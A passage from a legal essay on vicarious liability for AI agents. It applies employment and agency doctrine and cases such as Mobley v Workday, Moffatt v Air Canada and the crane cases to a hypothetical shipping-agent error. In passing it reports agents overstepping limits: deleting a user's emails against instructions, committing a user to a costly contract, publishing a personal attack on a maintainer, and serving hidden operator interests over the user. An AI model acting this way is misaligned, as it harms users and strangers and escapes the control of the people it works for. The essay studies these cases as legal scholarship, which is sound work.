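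Part of the evidence was an email rejecting Mobley in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Lin accepted that this could point to an automated decision. See and Tyman caution that it would also fit a simple cut-off the employer had chosen, such as a required qualification.

Lin was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. She imagined a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. The employers would not know, so if the vendor were not an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* quotes her warning against "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". The agent in her ruling is still the company, Workday, rather than its software. She was prepared to treat Workday as an agent because of the work its software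 does.

*Mobley* gives the warehouse owner only limited support. The claim is that Workday, as an agent, is directly liable under statutes that Lin read broadly because of their purpose. The warehouse owner would be trying to hold R liable for F's conduct, and Lin was not asked to hold the employers liable for Workday's. She also looked at which function the employers had delegated, rather than applying the common-law factors that distinguish employees from contractors, and a firm can delegate a function to either.

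The ruling also came before any evidence was presented, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In June 2026 another ruling allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

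Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and refuse permission for nationwide class claims. Workday says that, as a vendor, it "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, because recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

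Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday was anybody's agent, or that its software discriminated. If Lin accepts the job-by-job argument, Workday could be the legal agent of one customer but not of another with the same product, depending on how much each customer left to the software. That would complicate a class action, but it is normal in agency law, where courts look at each relationship on its facts.

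### When is a program's mistake the company's own?

Applying the test between companies leaves a problem that *Mobley* did not have to address. R can be vicariously liable for F only if F committed a tort. F did if its staff were careless in building or checking the freight-booking agent. But if they took reasonable care and the agent still accepted a wrong hazard class, the personhood objection applies to F's software instead of R's. If the law ignores the program's own conduct, F was not negligent, and R is not vicariously liable even if it controlled every detail of F's business.

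A court can reduce the problem by treating what a program does as an act of the company that deploys it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the site gave the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

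Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

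Rivers found Air Canada liable for its own negligent misrepresentation, not vicariously liable, because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers did not identify a careless employee or specify what tests the airline should have run. The false answer was almost enough by itself to establish liability, so the result is close to an employer's liability for a careless employee.

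English law may lead to a similar outcome. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, advise companies to tell users that a chatbot may be wrong and does not express the company's views. Such a warning might protect a company against claims from some customers, but it would not protect it against a claim from a stranger such as the warehouse owner, who never saw the website.

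Even so, *Moffatt* is a weak authority. It binds no other court, the sum was small, and the case was about a statement that a customer relied on. Under its reasoning, R could not argue that the sub-agent, rather than R, engaged F, and a California statute, AB 316, targets a similar defence. But proving that R engaged F does not prove that R did so carelessly. A court could look for carelessness in what R's people did beforehand, as the UK taskforce would, or it could compare the sub-agent's choice with what a careful clerk would have done and hold R to that standard. The second approach would in substance adopt the European expert group's proposal, whether or not the court called it vicarious liability.

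### What a court could do without new law

While AI systems remain outside the category of legal persons, the parts of the doctrine stand as follows.

| Part of the doctrine | Position today |
| :- | :- |
| Employer answers for an employee who misuses an AI agent | Applies as it always has |
| Control test between two companies | Applies, provided the company that did the work committed a tort |
| Company answers for its program's output as its own act | Has support for statements to customers; less certain for harm to strangers |
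| Power to direct a program | Evidence of what the company could have prevented; an employment relationship only by analogy |
| Employer answers for a program's error when no person was careless | Needs a new rule |
| Scope of employment for a program | Matters only if a court or legislature adopts that rule |

Judges created respondeat superior, so in principle they could extend it to software. An American court would have to depart from the Restatement's comment on computer programs, and an English court from the taskforce's reading of the law, though neither text is binding. Courts would find it harder to choose a standard for the program's performance and to decide whether the deployer or the developer takes the employer's place. A legislature could settle both questions before any harm occurred, so that insurers and companies would know their potential liability.

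Legislators could also remove the objection by making some AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this for advanced robots, and the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea again in a 2025 discussion paper. An AI system with legal personality could owe a duty and break it, and R could then be vicariously liable in the traditional way. But unless the law also required someone to fund the system, it would have no money to compensate the warehouse owner, who would still need R or another company to pay. Making that company directly liable would achieve the same result with less disruption.

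## Is an AI agent more like an employee or a contractor of the firm that uses it?

Even if a legislature made companies liable for their software as they are for human helpers, R and the warehouse owner would still disagree about whether the shipping sub-agent resembles a freight consultant or a clerk. To decide, a court would have to apply the control factors to software. This is easiest to try on R's relationship with its own agents, which doesn't involve F or T.

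### What R can direct

R has more power over the shipping sub-agent than most employers have over a clerk. R writes the standing instructions, so it can specify which carriers to use, require a second check of every hazard class or forbid battery shipments. It chooses which tools and accounts the sub-agent can use, how much the sub-agent can spend, and when it must stop and wait for a person. R's staff can watch a run as it happens, read the record afterwards or end the run early.

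Some of these powers are more reliable than others because the software enforces its limits, while a written instruction only influences the model. R can therefore prevent a booking more reliably than it can ensure that a booking is made carefully. Similarly, an employer can lock a clerk out of the payment system but can't make the clerk concentrate.

Approval steps are good evidence of control because a person at R makes the decision, but only for the steps they cover. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code may ask for approval before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network, and that OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. These prompts respond to technical risk, so an agent can agree to an expensive contract or book a dangerous shipment in an ordinary message without triggering one, unless someone has written a rule for that kind of message.

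Monitoring can be evidence that a worker is an employee or that they are a contractor. *The Department of Labor Is Right to Dump Algorithmic Management*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, criticises the 2024 federal regulation for treating monitoring through technology as control. It argues that monitoring is a sign that control is absent, because a business that contracts out work wants to know that the work is getting done. But according to the New York State Bar Association's *Reimagining Workers' Rights in the Gig Economy*, the UK Supreme Court held in *Uber v Aslam* that control through an algorithm can be real whatever the contract calls the relationship. Both sources concern software that manages people, but the distinction between controlling work and checking that it gets done also helps when people manage software. R's staff are supervising the work if they watch a run and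 can correct it, whereas if they only read a weekly summary, they are checking results, as they might with a consultant.

### The ten factors applied to software

| Factor in § 220(2) | Nearest fact about the system | What it suggests |
| :- | :- | :- |
| (a) Control over details | Instructions, permissions and approval steps | Employment, if R sets them |
| (b) Distinct business | Whether a vendor sells the agent's services to many customers | The vendor may be a contractor; the software has no business of its own |
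| (c) Local custom | How closely firms usually supervise such agents | Little, until firms settle on a practice |
| (d) Skill | What the model can do that R's staff can't | Both ways |
| (e) Tools and workplace | Who supplies the accounts, data and computers | Employment if R does, less so if a vendor does |
| (f) Length of the relationship | Minutes for one sub-agent, perhaps years for the system | Both ways |
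| (g) Method of payment | Subscription or usage fees | Nothing about the software |
| (h) Hirer's regular business | The task R assigns | Employment, for routine work such as returns |
| (i) The parties' belief | No equivalent | Nothing |
| (j) Whether the hirer is in business | The same as for people | A company is a likelier employer than a householder |

The method of payment doesn't help classify an AI agent. It helps with people because an hourly worker sells time to the firm, while a contractor on a fixed fee bears the cost of working slowly. An AI agent bears no such cost, and whether a vendor charges R by the month or by the completed task describes only R's bargain with the vendor. The parties' beliefs about their relationship don't help either, since a program can't agree to a status, and a vendor that markets its product as a "digital employee" has only given it a label.

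Skill and length of service are harder factors to apply. The sub-agent may have more information about freight rules than anyone at R, like a specialist contractor, but R can override its method by adding a sentence to its instructions. It may exist for only four minutes, like a contractor hired for one small job. But R may start thousands of sub-agents a year with the same instructions for the same task, and together they look more like a permanent employee.

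Most of the factors that still make sense favour the warehouse owner, at least for an agent that R configures itself. The answer to Harper's question about independent businesspeople is even clearer. No AI agent makes business decisions for its own benefit, so none could be a contractor on that test.

### Software as a servant

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, also concludes that AI systems resemble employees, or "servants" in the older term, and claims that they meet the vast majority of the § 220 criteria. Lior offers little support for this claim, pointing to a person's great control over which assignments the system receives. The legal test concerns control over how the worker carries out the assignment, and anyone who hires a contractor also chooses the assignment.

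Lior's real reason for the analogy is that it leads to strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Since an AI system can't pay damages, Lior wants strict liability to give the person in charge a reason to supervise the system well and to use it less where it is dangerous. Lior concedes that there is something "inherently false" about the analogy and defends strict liability even for readers who reject it. This policy argument is coherent, but it makes the ten factors unnecessary.

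Lior gives more practical guidance on who the employer would be. A court could look for the person who sent the system on the particular task, or for the person best able to monitor, supervise and guide it. Lior prefers the second approach because an AI system serves its principal continuously rather than task by task. In one example, a security robot runs over a child in a shopping centre's car park. If the centre owns the robot and chooses its route, the centre is the principal. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal too, and each would owe the child's family the full damages.

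The example is less strict than the theory, because the designer is liable for knowing about a defect and doing nothing, which is fault. On the same reasoning, R would be liable for the battery shipment without fault, because it directs the sub-agent. D would also be liable only if it had comparable power or knowledge, such as reports that its model often accepted wrong hazard classes.

### Is control over software stronger than control over people?

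In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) think it is a mistake to equate software with human agents. They worry that the comparison will lead to legal personhood for software and let companies avoid responsibility for their products. Even so, they provide some of the best evidence that a deployer can control an AI agent.

Agency law controls human agents through consent and the threat of penalties. An agent who exceeds the principal's authority may lose pay, owe damages or have to perform a contract personally. Neither consent nor penalties work on a program, so engineers restrict what it can do. They do much of this through application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed formats in which one program makes requests of another. The receiving program can require proof of identity, refuse a request or limit how many it accepts. A human buyer with a $500 limit might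 exceed it and hide the receipt, but software can't spend more than the limit if R builds it into the payment system.

In an example that Desai and Riedl adapt from a critic's warning, a historian asks an AI agent to buy any work on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that competing pricing programs have driven up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. The company would also have declined the payment if a human assistant had made the same mistake, but the automatic check matters more for an AI agent because it may attempt far more purchases.

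Desai and Riedl are persuasive about purchases, but their argument is weaker for the battery shipment. An API can catch a wrong password or an excessive price because the fault is visible in the request. R's sub-agent made a normal booking at a normal price, so an automatic check of that kind would not have stopped it. Some agents also avoid the limits that APIs create. OpenClaw, which Desai and Riedl discuss, can type commands directly into a user's computer and do almost anything the user could do. They cite the case of a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent ignored her instructions and deleted her emails.

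An agent may not serve the person using it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks the platform's instructions first, the application developer's second and the user's third. Desai and Riedl imagine a shopping agent that buys a $350 record player when an identical one costs $300, perhaps because its operator earns a commission from the more expensive shop. They argue that if the operator's hidden instructions can override the user's, the software would in legal terms be acting for the operator. R writes its own standing instructions, so by this reasoning it looks much more like an employer than does a consumer who types one sentence into another company's product.

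### Yao's contractor and the trip to Davos

Yao focuses mainly on users of that second kind. Yao compares a user who sets a goal and lets the agent work out the steps to someone who hires an independent contractor. The user controls what the agent should achieve, and the agent "controls the 'how.'" If the agent chooses a harmful method, Yao would usually place liability on the developer or deployer that gave it such broad capabilities, not on the user.

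The leading example is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. As Yao recounts it, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

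Yao proposes that courts classify the particular step that caused the harm by putting four questions to the interaction log, the timed record of what the user and the agent did:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
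4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yao includes steps that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or lie outside the user's ordinary environment.

If a chain connects the goal to the step, the control test applies, even if nobody authorised the step. If there is no chain, or the agent pursued a new ultimate aim that it never put to the user, Yao treats the agent as having gone on a frolic. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first and doesn't affect the classification.

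Heyneman had set a goal, and sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into a conference. If the log shows that the agent chose sponsorship for that purpose, the chain from his goal to its action is intact. Yao's account doesn't establish what permissions Heyneman had granted, but the agent crossed a high-risk boundary by making a large financial commitment while he was asleep. Yao would therefore apply the control test and treat Heyneman as the hirer of a contractor. The developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable for leaving out a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts.

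The outcome seems fair, but the contractor analogy does little to support it. The dispute was about whether Heyneman owed money under a contract, which under agency law depends on the authority he had given or appeared to give. A worker's power to bind the hirer usually depends on that authority, not on whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. As Desai and Riedl explain, a legal agent has implied authority for steps that it reasonably believes the principal has agreed to. It is hard to see how a request for meetings could cover a $31,000 sponsorship.

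Yao's test also differs from the law it is based on. It gives weight to the fact that the user left the method to the agent, but under the Restatement, what matters is who had the right to control the method, even if no one used that right. An employer who tells a cook to make dinner for twelve has also set only a goal, but still has the right to control how the cook makes it. The victim of a human contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent can't pay, so Yao has to find another defendant, and compares the developer to a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools without limits on their use.

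R would gain little from Yao's approach, which protects users who had no part in deciding what the agent could do. R built its purchasing agent on D's model, selected its tools and left the sub-agent free to book dangerous goods without approval. The first three of the four questions could go in R's favour, but the last would not, and R would still have failed to add a confirmation step.

### Control and benefit

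A corporation can act only through others, and the law treats employees' conduct as the corporation's because the corporation controls and benefits from it. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) argues that a corporation controls and benefits from its algorithms in the same way, so the same reasons apply equally to them. At present, a victim often has to search for an earlier careless act by a person. For example, after a robot in a car parts plant killed Wanda Holbrook in 2015, her husband sued five robotics companies. He had to identify negligence that had indirectly caused her death, because he couldn't simply argue that one of the companies had killed her.

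*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) calls an algorithm "employed" if a corporation has substantial control over it and receives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. As a reason to act soon, the article reports that some corporations have noticed the gap in the law and are automating work to reduce their liability.

Both conditions must hold. Diamantis (2020), an earlier summary of the theory, explains that liability would be unfair to a company that never sought to benefit from the algorithm, and unproductive against one without enough control to fix it. "Control" here includes the power to design, monitor and modify the system, not just to direct a particular job. This broader meaning suits software, since the best way to prevent the next wrong booking is usually to change the system before it runs again.

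Adding benefit to the test is useful because it brings in the enterprise-risk argument, which the ten factors mostly leave out. R handles returns as part of running its shop, so R should bear the cost when they go wrong. But D and R may both count as employers under the test. D earns fees from R's use of the model and can retrain it, and R receives the service and can rewrite the instructions. Much of the case would depend on whether D's benefit and control are "substantial", a word the court would have to define almost from scratch.

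Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, lists criteria for judging models of vicarious liability for algorithms and concludes that most available models fail them. The criteria include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for explainable programming.

### Why the test finds employees everywhere or nowhere

Any version of the control test has to specify how much power over software is enough. If the power to configure and stop an agent is enough, nearly every AI agent is an employee, and by the same reasoning so is a spreadsheet. The test would then impose strict liability on almost everyone who uses an agent. Lior would welcome that result, but a court could adopt it more honestly without discussing employment. If only step-by-step direction counts, almost no AI agent is an employee, because companies use agents to avoid giving such direction. The few programs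 that qualified would be ordinary tools, and the law already treats a person who works a tool step by step as the one who acts.

The test avoids this problem with people because contractors have rights of their own. A freight consultant can refuse R's instructions about how to choose a carrier, and R may breach the contract if it insists. A clerk who refuses the same instructions can lose the job. R therefore has the right to control the clerk's method but not the consultant's, and a court can determine who holds that right by reading the contract and looking at how the parties behave.

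Software has no right to refuse instructions. If R lacks some power over an agent, the reason is technical or another company controls the settings. The control test therefore can't sort the agents R configures into employees and contractors, but it can still help a court choose between companies. If R rents a finished shipping agent whose vendor writes the instructions, picks the tools and lets customers change neither, R is in much the same position as the client of a freight consultant. The vendor fills the consultant's role, as a business that can buy insurance and defend a lawsuit. If R assembles its own agent, no other business fills that role. D supplied a general ability to read and write, but R applied it to returned batteries.

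R is therefore the most likely employer of its own agent, if the law requires one. Whether R should pay for every error depends on whether legislators or judges accept the reasons for strict liability, not on the ten factors.

### Retained control

For human workers, American law has a middle course between the employee and contractor rules. Under § 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a firm that hires an independent contractor but keeps control of part of the work can be liable for physical harm if it uses that control carelessly. The firm is liable for its own negligence, and the worker remains a contractor.

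In *Lee Lewis Construction v. Harrison* (2001), a subcontractor's employee fell to his death from the tenth storey of a Texas hospital. The general contractor's superintendent had seen and approved the fall protection, which had no independent lifeline. The Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the general contractor because it had kept the right to control the safety measures that failed.

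Under the American Law Institute's comments on § 414, the firm must keep enough supervision that the contractor is not entirely free to work in its own way. It isn't enough for the firm to have powers that almost every hirer keeps, such as the power to stop or restart the work, inspect its progress, receive reports or make suggestions that the contractor is free to ignore.

This distinction suits AI agents better than a choice between employee and contractor. A firm would retain control over part of an agent's work if it imposed a compulsory procedure, a fixed list of carriers or an approval rule for that part, but a stop button and a dashboard would not be enough by themselves. Suppose R required a manager to approve every shipment of dangerous goods, and the manager approved the batteries without opening the paperwork. R would have retained control of that step and exercised it carelessly.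 Because the careless person was R's own manager, the warehouse owner would not have to show that a program committed a tort.

The same feature limits the rule. If R designed its checks sensibly and its staff followed them, the warehouse owner cannot recover under § 414, even though R would have had to pay for the same mistake by a clerk. The rule also covers only physical harm, which includes the burnt goods but not a loss like Heyneman's.

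A court should be cautious about also borrowing § 414's exclusions. The law lets a hirer keep the power to stop the work without further responsibility because a contractor is looking after the rest of the job. When R leaves a step to its sub-agent, no one else is looking after that step. R shouldn't be able to treat it as somebody else's responsibility, and R's ordinary duty of care should cover the decision to leave it unsupervised. For software, § 414 is much more useful for deciding which settings count as control than for excusing a firm that chose to have few of them.

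### Can software go on a frolic?

Yao also borrows the idea of a frolic from employment law. An agent is on a "computational frolic" if it abandons the user's goal during a run without checking with anyone. In Yao's account, the user is then no longer responsible, just as an employer is not responsible for a driver who abandons the delivery round, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

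Yao's main illustration comes from lawsuits against Character Technologies, which makes AI companions. In the scenario, a companion chatbot drifts over many conversations until it encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm, though the user never asked for this. Holding the developer responsible makes sense, but it doesn't require the frolic rule, which protects an employer from a claim by an injured stranger. Here the user is the victim, and nobody was trying to hold the user liable.

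An incident from February 2026 that harmed a stranger is a better test. A software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had reportedly told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao thinks the agent was pursuing the operator's goal at first and moved towards a frolic when it wrote the attack. But the attack could also have been a crude way of getting the code accepted, in which case the agent was still pursuing the operator's goal. The log might not show which description is right, because an agent can record a sub-goal, such as "respond to criticism", that fits both.

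Lior reaches the opposite conclusion, that nothing an AI system does can fall outside its principal's liability, because the system exists only to serve that principal. Lior makes one exception in practice, for hacking. An outsider who hacks the system becomes its temporary principal, but hackers are hard to find and the operator could have done little to prevent the attack, so Lior would usually make the designer or manufacturer pay.

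Lior's argument is stronger, although the claim that software always serves its principal goes too far. Unlike an employee on a frolic, an agent that drifts has no private errand to blame, and the victim cannot sue it. Drift is also a known risk of running an agent for long periods with little supervision, so the enterprise-risk argument applies to it.

Yao's two analogies are also hard to combine. A person who hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's methods, so there is usually no vicarious liability that a frolic could end. Users would escape liability, except for their own negligence, both when the agent pursued their goal by a harmful method and when it abandoned the goal. That may be acceptable for a consumer using a ready-made product. But if R could use the same argument, it would owe the warehouse owner less the further its agent had strayed from R's instructions.

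## Who answers when an agent hands work to another agent or a tool?

R's power to direct the work ends when its shipping sub-agent sends a task to F, whose agent calls T's classification tool. F and T are separate companies, each with its own staff, customers and insurance. Courts dealt with such chains long before software, because people who take on a job often pass part of it to someone else.

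Whether a firm is liable can depend on who is claiming. A customer whose job went wrong wants compensation from the firm it dealt with. A stranger such as the warehouse owner hired nobody, and has to find out which firms in the chain can be sued in tort. F might owe R compensation for T's mistake under their contract but owe the warehouse owner nothing.

### Legal subagents

A legal agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does (*Restatement (Third) of Agency* § 3.15, discussed in Kolt (2026), *Governing AI Agents*). If R hires a human freight broker, and the broker appoints a colleague at another firm to deal with customs on R's behalf, the broker is responsible to R for the colleague's errors.

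By default, a legal agent may not delegate, because the principal chose that agent's judgment and not somebody else's. Kolt describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency, when the agent cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, add that an agent can always delegate a purely mechanical act, since nobody relies on the agent's judgment for that.

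Programs cannot be legal agents, so these rules do not apply to R's purchasing agent or its shipping sub-agent. F can be a legal subagent, but there is no legal agent between R and F. If the law treats the booking as R's own act, R engaged F directly, however many programs R used. The next possible subagent in the chain is T, which F appointed.

Even that is uncertain, because F and T may not be legal agents of anyone. Kolt reports that, according to the Restatement's comments, it is often unclear whether someone is an agent of one party, a subagent, an agent of several principals or just a provider of services. A firm can also change roles during a transaction. F might act for R when it asks carriers for prices, and for the carrier when it issues the carrier's paperwork. T answers a query and has no power to commit R to anything, so it looks most like a provider of services. If it is one,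 § 3.15 does not cover its mistake, and R's claim against F depends on what F promised.

### Agents that create agents

Kolt doubts that agency law can fully govern AI agents that appoint others. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create more agents to help with a task. Kolt asks when an AI agent should have the authority to do this, and whether it should also be able to engage people. OpenAI has described a test in which researchers used its GPT-4 model to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. Kolt also asks whether an AI sub-agent should disclose information only to the agent that created it or to the human principal too, and whose interests should come first if they conflict.

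The existing rule on authority depends on what the appointing agent reasonably believes, which is difficult and controversial to determine for an AI agent. A court could avoid the problem by looking at R's conduct instead. R installed software that starts sub-agents by default, gave it a way to reach outside agents and did not require approval for new ones. If R had given a human manager the same freedom, few judges would accept that R had never agreed to any delegation.

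Kolt's question about disclosure is harder to answer from R's conduct. A human subagent who doubted the hazard class could call the principal directly, but in Anthropic's design a sub-agent returns only its final message to the orchestrator. If R's shipping sub-agent had recorded such a doubt while working but left it out of that message, the doubt would be in a transcript that R's staff might never open.

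Blycha and colleagues think the reason for the rule against delegation may apply more strongly to AI agents than to people, because software can create sub-agents faster and in greater numbers than any principal could review. In November 2026, they proposed requiring firms to decide in advance whether an agent may create others, for what purpose, how many, and how many layers deep. Firms would record these decisions in a legal document that software can enforce.

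A registry would list each new agent under its creator and tie it to one responsible legal person. The new agent could not have wider permissions than its creator, and a firm could disable a whole tree of agents by revoking one credential. An agent could not approve a request from an agent it had created.

For agents inside R, the proposal mostly confirms what a court would probably decide anyway, that R is the company behind the whole tree. It would be more useful at the boundary with F, because F could check which company the sub-agent represented and what it had permission to do. The proposal also relies on firms allocating liability among themselves by contract. R and F can agree which of them will bear a loss, but they cannot sign away the warehouse owner's right to sue either of them. Blycha and colleagues plan to test the design in simulations but have not yet done so, and they accept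 that it would not stop someone from copying an openly available model onto unregistered hardware.

### The collecting banks

In the nineteenth century, American courts decided many disputes over services that customers bought from one firm but several firms carried out. For example, a bank would agree to collect money due in a distant city and send the papers to a correspondent bank there. When the correspondent made a mistake, the customer often sued the first bank.

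The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exchange National Bank of Pittsburgh v. Third National Bank of New York* (1884). The Pittsburgh bank held eleven drafts, which are written orders to pay a sum on a later date. The drafts were addressed to Walter Conger as secretary of the Newark Tea Tray Company, but the bank understood that the company itself would pay them. The Pittsburgh bank sent the drafts to the New York bank for collection, and the New York bank forwarded them to a bank in Newark.

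The Newark bank accepted Conger's personal promise to pay, even though he had told its cashier that he would not sign on the company's behalf. The Pittsburgh bank did not learn of this until after the first draft came due. By then, the people who had issued and endorsed the drafts were insolvent.

State courts disagreed about whether a bank was liable for the neglect of a correspondent it used to collect in another city. A Federal Reserve Board document calls the two positions the Massachusetts rule and the New York rule. Under the Massachusetts rule, which the Supreme Court found in eight states, the first bank only had to choose its correspondent carefully. The customer knew that the bank's own staff could not collect in another city, so the customer had implicitly agreed to a subagent and accepted the risk of the subagent's neglect. Courts in New York, four other states and England held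 the first bank liable for everyone it used.

The Supreme Court chose the New York rule. It held that the New York bank had undertaken "to do the thing, and not merely to procure it to be done". A bank could limit its responsibility by agreeing only to pass the papers on, and would then be liable only for choosing a correspondent carelessly or acting in bad faith. The Court also noted that the Newark bank might not be directly liable to the Pittsburgh bank. If the New York bank were not liable either, the Pittsburgh bank would have no remedy.

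Legislatures can change this default. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Reserve Bank v. Malloy* (1924), a state statute altered the usual rule that the second bank was not responsible to the customer. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for every state's commercial law, later moved cheque collection closer to the Massachusetts rule, under which a bank that uses ordinary care is generally not liable for another bank's mistakes.

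The distinction between doing a job and passing it on still works well for AI agents run by different companies. F's agent accepted a shipping task and returned a booking, so F appears to have undertaken to arrange the shipment properly, including the hazard class, and R would have a good claim against F for T's error. A directory service that only forwarded R's request to an available freight agent, and told R so, would be more like a bank that agreed to transmit the papers. It would be liable to R only if it chose that agent carelessly.

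The argument for the Massachusetts rule is also weaker here. The Pittsburgh bank must have expected the New York bank to use somebody in Newark, but R's managers may have assumed that F classified goods itself. If so, it is hard to say that they agreed to bear the risk of T's mistakes.

But the bank cases are all about customers. They could help R recover money from F after R pays for the fire, but they do not make F liable to the warehouse owner for T's negligence.

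### Workers on loan

Claims by strangers more closely resemble cases about accidents that happen while one employer's worker is on loan to another. Many of the English cases involve cranes. In *Donovan v Laing, Wharton and Down Construction Syndicate Ltd* (1893), a firm supplied a crane and driver to another firm, which had complete control over how the driver worked the crane. The court held that the supplier was not liable for the driver's negligence while he was under the other firm's control.

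In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), the House of Lords made it much harder for a supplier to escape liability. The board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The stevedores directed the loading but had no say in how the driver handled the crane. He injured a worker by driving it negligently. The hire contract said he was the stevedores' employee, but the Lords held the board liable because a regular employer has a heavy burden to prove that responsibility has moved to someone else. The board would have had to show that the stevedores had the right to tell him how to drive the crane.

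English courts assumed for 180 years that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a wrong. The Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in *Viasystems* (2005). A contractor installing air conditioning in a factory subcontracted the ducting to a second firm, which used fitters and fitters' mates supplied by a third. One mate crawled through a section of duct and damaged the fire protection system, which flooded the factory.

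In *Viasystems*, Lord Justice May found that the second and third firms were both entitled to stop the worker and were therefore both liable. Lord Justice Rix agreed on the result, but he asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that both should answer for him. Each firm had to contribute half the damages.

The UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in a 2012 case about abuse by members of a religious order who taught at a school. It held that courts deciding whether two employers share liability should look separately at the worker's relationship with each, and should not use the strict *Mersey Docks* test. It also observed that many employees now have skills that nobody else in the company could direct, so control today means the employer can direct what they do, not how they do it.

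American courts can also hold both employers liable. In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (Arizona Supreme Court, 2010), Bowen had lent two workers to Phelps Dodge, which ran a copper smelter. The workers removed some ramps and strung yellow caution tape across the gap. James Tarron leaned on the tape, thinking there was a handrail, and fell about eighteen feet. Under the labour agreement, Phelps Dodge was not to control how the workers did their jobs, but there was ample evidence that it did.

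The trial judge treated the agreement as decisive and held Bowen vicariously liable. The Arizona Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agreement was only evidence and that Bowen might have given up its right of control in practice. It said a jury should consider factors much like those in § 220, along with which employer was better placed to prevent the injury. The Court also rejected a test based on whose business the workers were furthering, since a firm that lends workers always furthers its own business by doing so.

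The first jury had put Tarron's damages at $1.5 million and assigned 60% of the fault to Bowen, 38% to Phelps Dodge and 2% to Tarron. Tarron could recover only workers' compensation from Phelps Dodge. He would get $900,000 from Bowen if a new jury found that Bowen had kept its right of control, and nothing from the lawsuit if it found that Bowen had given up that right.

A company that rents a general model and writes its own instructions, as R does with D, is like a firm that hires a crane and supplies the driver. A company that sends a task to another firm's finished agent, as R does with F, is more like the stevedores in the crane cases, who could say where the cargo should go but not how to work the controls.

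Because a program cannot commit a tort, these cases apply directly only when people at one of the companies were careless. But they establish that a contract between two firms does not by itself determine which of them someone outside it can sue, and that both may have to pay.

Monitoring another firm's work is also not enough. In *Biffa Waste Services Ltd and Another v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese Gmbh* (2008), the Court of Appeal ruled that workers who caused a fire at a waste plant were too independent to count as borrowed employees, because supervising them did not amount to controlling them. The UK Supreme Court later thought the facts could arguably have supported shared liability. R would have a stronger defence than the defendant in *Biffa* if it received only status updates from F's agent.

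### Franchisors as a model for developers

Franchising may be another parallel to D's relationship with R. A franchisor licenses its brand and methods to independent owners and sets standards for them, often in great detail, without running their shops.

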